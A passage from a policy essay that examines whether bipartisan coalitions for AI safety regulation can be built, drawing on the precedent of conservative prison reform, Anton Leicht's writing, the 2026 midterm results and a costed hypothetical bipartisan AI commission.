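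The list shows that the fellowship reaches people in useful positions, but it doesn't show that the fellowship helped them get those positions. Shea Throckmorton, a fellow in early 2026, was already campaign director of the AI team at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) when AFPI announced the team in October 2025 (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). R Street lists no placements, and its participants already have jobs in Congress. The Horizon Institute's fellowship comes closer to creating new positions, because it pays its fellows' salaries.

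AFPI's own AI team may be the most promising effort on the right. Brooke Rollins, Marc Levin's former boss at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, helped found AFPI. Stewart chaired the AI team at its launch, and Yusuf Mahmood was its policy director. A month later, the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced a three-year, $10 million AI initiative. This would let staff spend three years on one subject inside a trusted conservative institution, which is close to how Levin became an expert. But the money also covers workforce development and American leadership in AI, so only part of it will pay for work on severe risks.

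The first conservative fellows took the course in the summer of 2025, too recently to judge their careers. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and Republican committee staffs will shrink. Six of the 15 fellows in Congress worked for committees. If they lose those jobs, it will be worth checking whether they keep working on AI and whether any Democrats ask for their advice.

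## Do the conditions that helped these coalitions exist in AI policy?

Only some of these conditions exist in AI policy. People in both parties have their own reasons to want AI safeguards, and neither party has a settled position. But conservatives took up prison reform when crime was falling, had about two decades to work on it and faced no powerful opponent inside their own party. AI is attracting more attention, many people in the field think they have only a few years, and some of the richest opponents of regulation belong to the Republican coalition.

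### Attention is rising, mostly on data centers

After years of falling crime had made the issue less salient, Republicans could support shorter sentences with less fear of how voters would react. AI, by contrast, is gaining salience faster than any other issue, according to *AI populism's warning shots* (2026).

Estimates of AI's influence on the 2026 elections depend on how pollsters asked about it. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said only 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option. Both can be true, because a voter may have several major concerns and still care most about prices.

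Voters were clearer about construction, siding against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The most prominent part of AI policy is also the most partisan, which fits the fear that attention divides people. But one set of scores can't show whether the attention or the partisan divide came first, and President Trump's praise for data centers may have divided the parties even without the attention.

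Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects more public attention to make AI policy worse. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), he argues that voters will notice that AI matters but won't be able to see what it is doing, so politicians will attach it to whatever they already campaign on, such as corporate power or the cost of living. He expects support for an AI bill to depend on how the public feels about those subjects, and the bill's details to be worse as a result.

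Leicht would accept publicity for policies that can't pass without it, such as large payments to displaced workers. He would avoid publicity for rules on the most advanced models, because he thinks a rule that is only roughly right could do more harm than no rule.

Public anger is better at blocking policies than at passing them. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, after objections from people as different as Nashville artists and Steve Bannon's audience. Like the opponents of the Common Core, these objectors only had to agree on what they disliked. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht warns that such an alliance doesn't make safety rules for advanced models any more likely.

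### Which arguments lead to severe risk?

This table lists arguments that each side already uses. The last two columns are a judgment about where each could lead.

| Argument | Toward severe risk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Right:** children and family | Testing models for deception and manipulation | Age checks and limits on chatbots |
| **Right:** human dignity | Keeping people in control of important decisions | Rules on artificial companions |
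| **Right:** national security | Testing for help with weapons, and protecting models from theft | Fewer rules, in order to beat China |
| **Right:** distrust of large firms | Outside checks on AI developers | Disputes over social media censorship |
| **Left:** labor | Limits on systems that could replace people throughout the economy | Taxes on automation and job protection |
| **Left:** concentrated power | Oversight of models that companies use only internally | Breaking up companies or taxing billionaires |
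| **Left:** consumer protection | Safety tests before release | Scams, prices and biased software |

National security offers the most direct route, but Republicans disagree about what it requires. In *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* (2025), Leicht points out that the Biden administration restricted chip exports to win the AI race, and that David Sacks then dropped the restrictions for the same reason. Winning could mean military supremacy, bargaining power over other countries, export income or worldwide use of American models. A legislator who wants to win may therefore support tight controls or almost none.

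Distrust of technology companies creates a different problem for conservatives. If companies shouldn't decide how to develop AI, the obvious alternative is government, which many conservatives trust even less.

Arguments about jobs or children could still lead people to care about severe AI risk. Leicht suggests writing child safety rules that test AI systems for an underlying tendency to deceive or flatter users, which also matters in more powerful systems. It is uncertain whether parents who get an age limit will keep supporting broader tests.

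Who makes the argument also matters. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025), Leicht observes that AI policy groups rushed to adopt Republican language after the 2024 election, although few of their staff had experience in party politics. He thinks Republican officials recognize this as opportunism, and that a group can also lose its standing with Democrats by doing it. Elsewhere he mocks the habit of "reluctantly making left-wing policy while obsequiously waving American flags." Pat Nolan could talk to conservatives about prisons because he had been one of them for decades, a history that a safety group can't acquire by changing its slogans.

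### Opponents with money but few voters

No core Republican group had much to lose from shorter prison sentences, but AI investors could lose a great deal from regulation. According to Leicht's *The Devil You Know* (2025), these investors and their allies, often called the "tech right," gave Trump expert staff, business connections, economic credibility and campaign money.

The tech right brings few votes, however. Religious conservatives and populists have supporters in states Republicans need, while software engineers are few and mostly live in places Republicans won't win. The tech right is also weaker in this respect than the oil and coal industries, which have workers in many Republican states. Leicht concludes that the tech right does best on subjects the rest of the party ignores.

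That conclusion is a problem for Leicht's preference for quiet legislation, because the industry has the most influence when few people are watching. He responds that AI companies should compromise early, since refusing will push their critics to stir up the public. If the companies don't compromise, keeping the issue quiet mainly helps them.

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* places most elected Republicans between the optimists and the skeptics. They usually side with business but will make small concessions, such as asking data centers to pay more for electricity. They can be persuaded, and their support for stricter rules will probably depend on what those rules cost.

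Leicht also offers an explanation for why Sacks attacked AI safety advocates more often than he attacked populists who wanted tougher limits on technology. Attacking worries about jobs or children would have started a fight with Republican senators, whereas safety advocates had nobody in the party to defend them. If this is right, even a few trusted Republican experts could make such attacks politically riskier. Leicht wrote this in October 2025, before Representative Celeste Maloy backed binding safety standards.

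Leicht doubted that the industry could copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that frightened politicians who didn't care much about cryptocurrency. Voters care about AI, which gives politicians a reason to resist the industry. Leading the Future's defeats are consistent with Leicht's doubt, but they were a limited test. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million.

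The industry is also divided. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, so one of the leading AI companies is paying for much of the campaign to regulate AI. Environmentalists lacked this advantage in the 1990s, though critics can say that Anthropic wants rules that suit its own business.

### Two decades or one year?

Nolan began recruiting conservatives in the 1990s, but the First Step Act didn't pass until 2018. Leicht recalls that after the 2024 election, many people in AI policy concluded that transformative systems might arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. On that forecast, a coalition that starts now has about two years.

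The best opportunity for legislation may be shorter still. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted that it would begin when the new Congress met in January 2027 and end around the close of that year, as presidential candidates began to campaign. Candidates who want to run on an issue have less reason to settle it first. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an August 2026 interview, he still expected both parties to feel they couldn't face another election having done nothing, though Congress may not act.

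Marc Levin was useful to Texas legislators within two years of starting work on prisons, but he was studying a single state's system that had years of records. The people who will draft AI bills in 2027 mostly need to know the subject already. Training beginners now would help with later bills.

Leicht thinks that even if very advanced AI arrives by 2028, governments will still have to decide afterwards how people may use it, what to do about jobs and how to deal with other countries. He makes an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself, which could leave little time for policy. People who consider that likely have good reason to doubt any plan that depends on 20-year careers.

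### Skills that a signature can't supply

Right on Crime's supporters could sign six general principles and leave the details to others. Proposals about AI go out of date much faster. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht cites the example of a rule for models whose training used more than about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Such a rule makes sense if more training is the main way to make a model more capable. But developers also learned to improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so a model below the limit could be more dangerous than one above it.

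A former senator who had endorsed the old number would need a specialist to explain why it should change. Voters who had campaigned for the old number might see the change as a betrayal.

Prison reformers could also count prisoners, crimes and dollars. There is no similar count of how far a law has reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. Leicht contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners can use the number of deaths to judge whether seat belt laws are enough or cars need a different design. In AI, politicians have to rely more on experts to judge whether a policy is working, so it matters more that each party has experts it trusts.

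### Build a movement or keep quiet?

Supporters of a broad alliance say private persuasion has already failed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco that drew at most a couple of hundred people. It also cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about existential risk won't build the civil society movement it advocates.

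John Sherman, who runs a group that explains these risks to the public, would therefore start with parents, workers and neighbors of data centers. Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for Humans First, argues that Congress will act on AI anyway and that organized groups will shape what it does. If safety advocates stay out of politics, he expects Congress to ignore their concerns.

Leicht thinks a popular movement would drift toward whatever its members cared about most, such as jobs or the environment. He also thinks organizers would undermine the public support that already exists. Senators took the opposition to the moratorium seriously because it looked genuine, and paid organizing would let opponents dismiss future calls as astroturf. The later accusations against Humans First suggest that he was right to expect this attack, though not necessarily right about its effect on voters.

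Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, communities fighting data centers and researchers who study advanced AI. A broad alliance on the left could also put off the right. One reader argued in a comment on Transformer that populist conservatives can take both mass unemployment and extinction seriously, but only if advocates address their priorities and don't present AI as another left-wing cause.

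The sharpest exchange concerns a pause in AI development. Leicht fears that safety advocates would help make a pause popular but lose control of its terms, and that Congress might then stop only American companies, without an international agreement. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that a movement against AI is coming anyway, so advocates should join and try to steer it. It also rejects his use of passing laws as the measure of success, since a modest law may still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

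Leicht agreed that the movement was coming but doubted that advocates could steer it precisely enough. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Bernie Sanders's data center bill already included a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without similar protections. This is some evidence that a populist bill can include safety advocates' demands, although Leicht gives the bill essentially no chance of becoming law.

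Much of this disagreement depends on how precise a law must be to be useful. A large movement with imprecise demands is worth building if almost any slowdown reduces the danger, but a badly designed pause could be worse than none if it would move development abroad or into secret projects.

Some Democrats would accept a partisan fight over AI. *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) reports that Democratic strategists see the backlash against technology companies as a way to win back populist voters, though party leaders have been reluctant. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Democrats turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. A partisan campaign can make clearer demands because it doesn't have to satisfy both sides. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*),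 but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. A partisan campaign therefore makes most sense for people who think there is time to wait.

Others think the important divisions are within each party. The American Conservative notes that Republicans who are otherwise friendly to AI disagree about selling advanced chips to China. Leicht expects a similar split among Democrats, with left-wing populists attacking the industry and moderates such as California's Gavin Newsom trying not to alienate it. Newsweek's scores support this view on every issue except data centers. The wider party gap that NOTUS found was in general attitudes to AI, not in views on particular safety rules.

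### An AI panel on the biodefense model

Suppose a foundation decides in January 2027 to create an AI panel like the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The salaries and fees below are invented but realistic.

| Layer | First-year cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Six former officials, three from each party, paid $9,000 each for each of four meetings | $216,000 | Their parties respect them but don't follow them on technology |
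| Six expert advisers, paid $1,500 a day for ten days each | $90,000 | Most have worked for AI companies or depend on the same donor |
| A director and a policy analyst | $350,000 | One leaves for a government job before the report is ready |
| Two technical researchers | $500,000 | AI companies offer them much more money |
| Meetings, travel and publicity | $200,000 | The panel gets press coverage but little time with committees |
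| Host institution, charging 10 percent | $136,000 | One party distrusts the host |
| **Total** | **About $1.5 million** | |

This is more than twice the biodefense panel's first budget of about $570,000, mainly because of the technical staff. It is close to the roughly $1.3 million a year the panel later received under its 2018 grant.

The biodefense panel published its first report almost 11 months after its first meeting. If the AI panel took two months to recruit members and then worked at the same speed, it would report in early 2028, by which time Leicht expects the opportunity for legislation to have closed. It could publish a short paper on one question much sooner. The biodefense commission released its AI recommendations about a month after a one-day meeting, but it had experienced staff and members who already knew one another. A new panel might publish its first paper by summer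 2027.

The panel's choice of question would matter more than the schedule. More money for testing laboratories would be easy to recommend, as it was for the biodefense commission. The harder question is whether the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model, as all three main bills in Congress would allow. The panel would have little to add to the debate over those bills if it avoided that question, but if it supported blocking, its Republican members would have to defend their position to the tech right.

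The panel would also need information that it couldn't force anyone to provide. Companies could share only the test results that made them look careful, or stop cooperating after a critical draft. The panel would need written agreements on access and publication before its first meeting, and negotiating them could use up the time saved by starting with a short paper.
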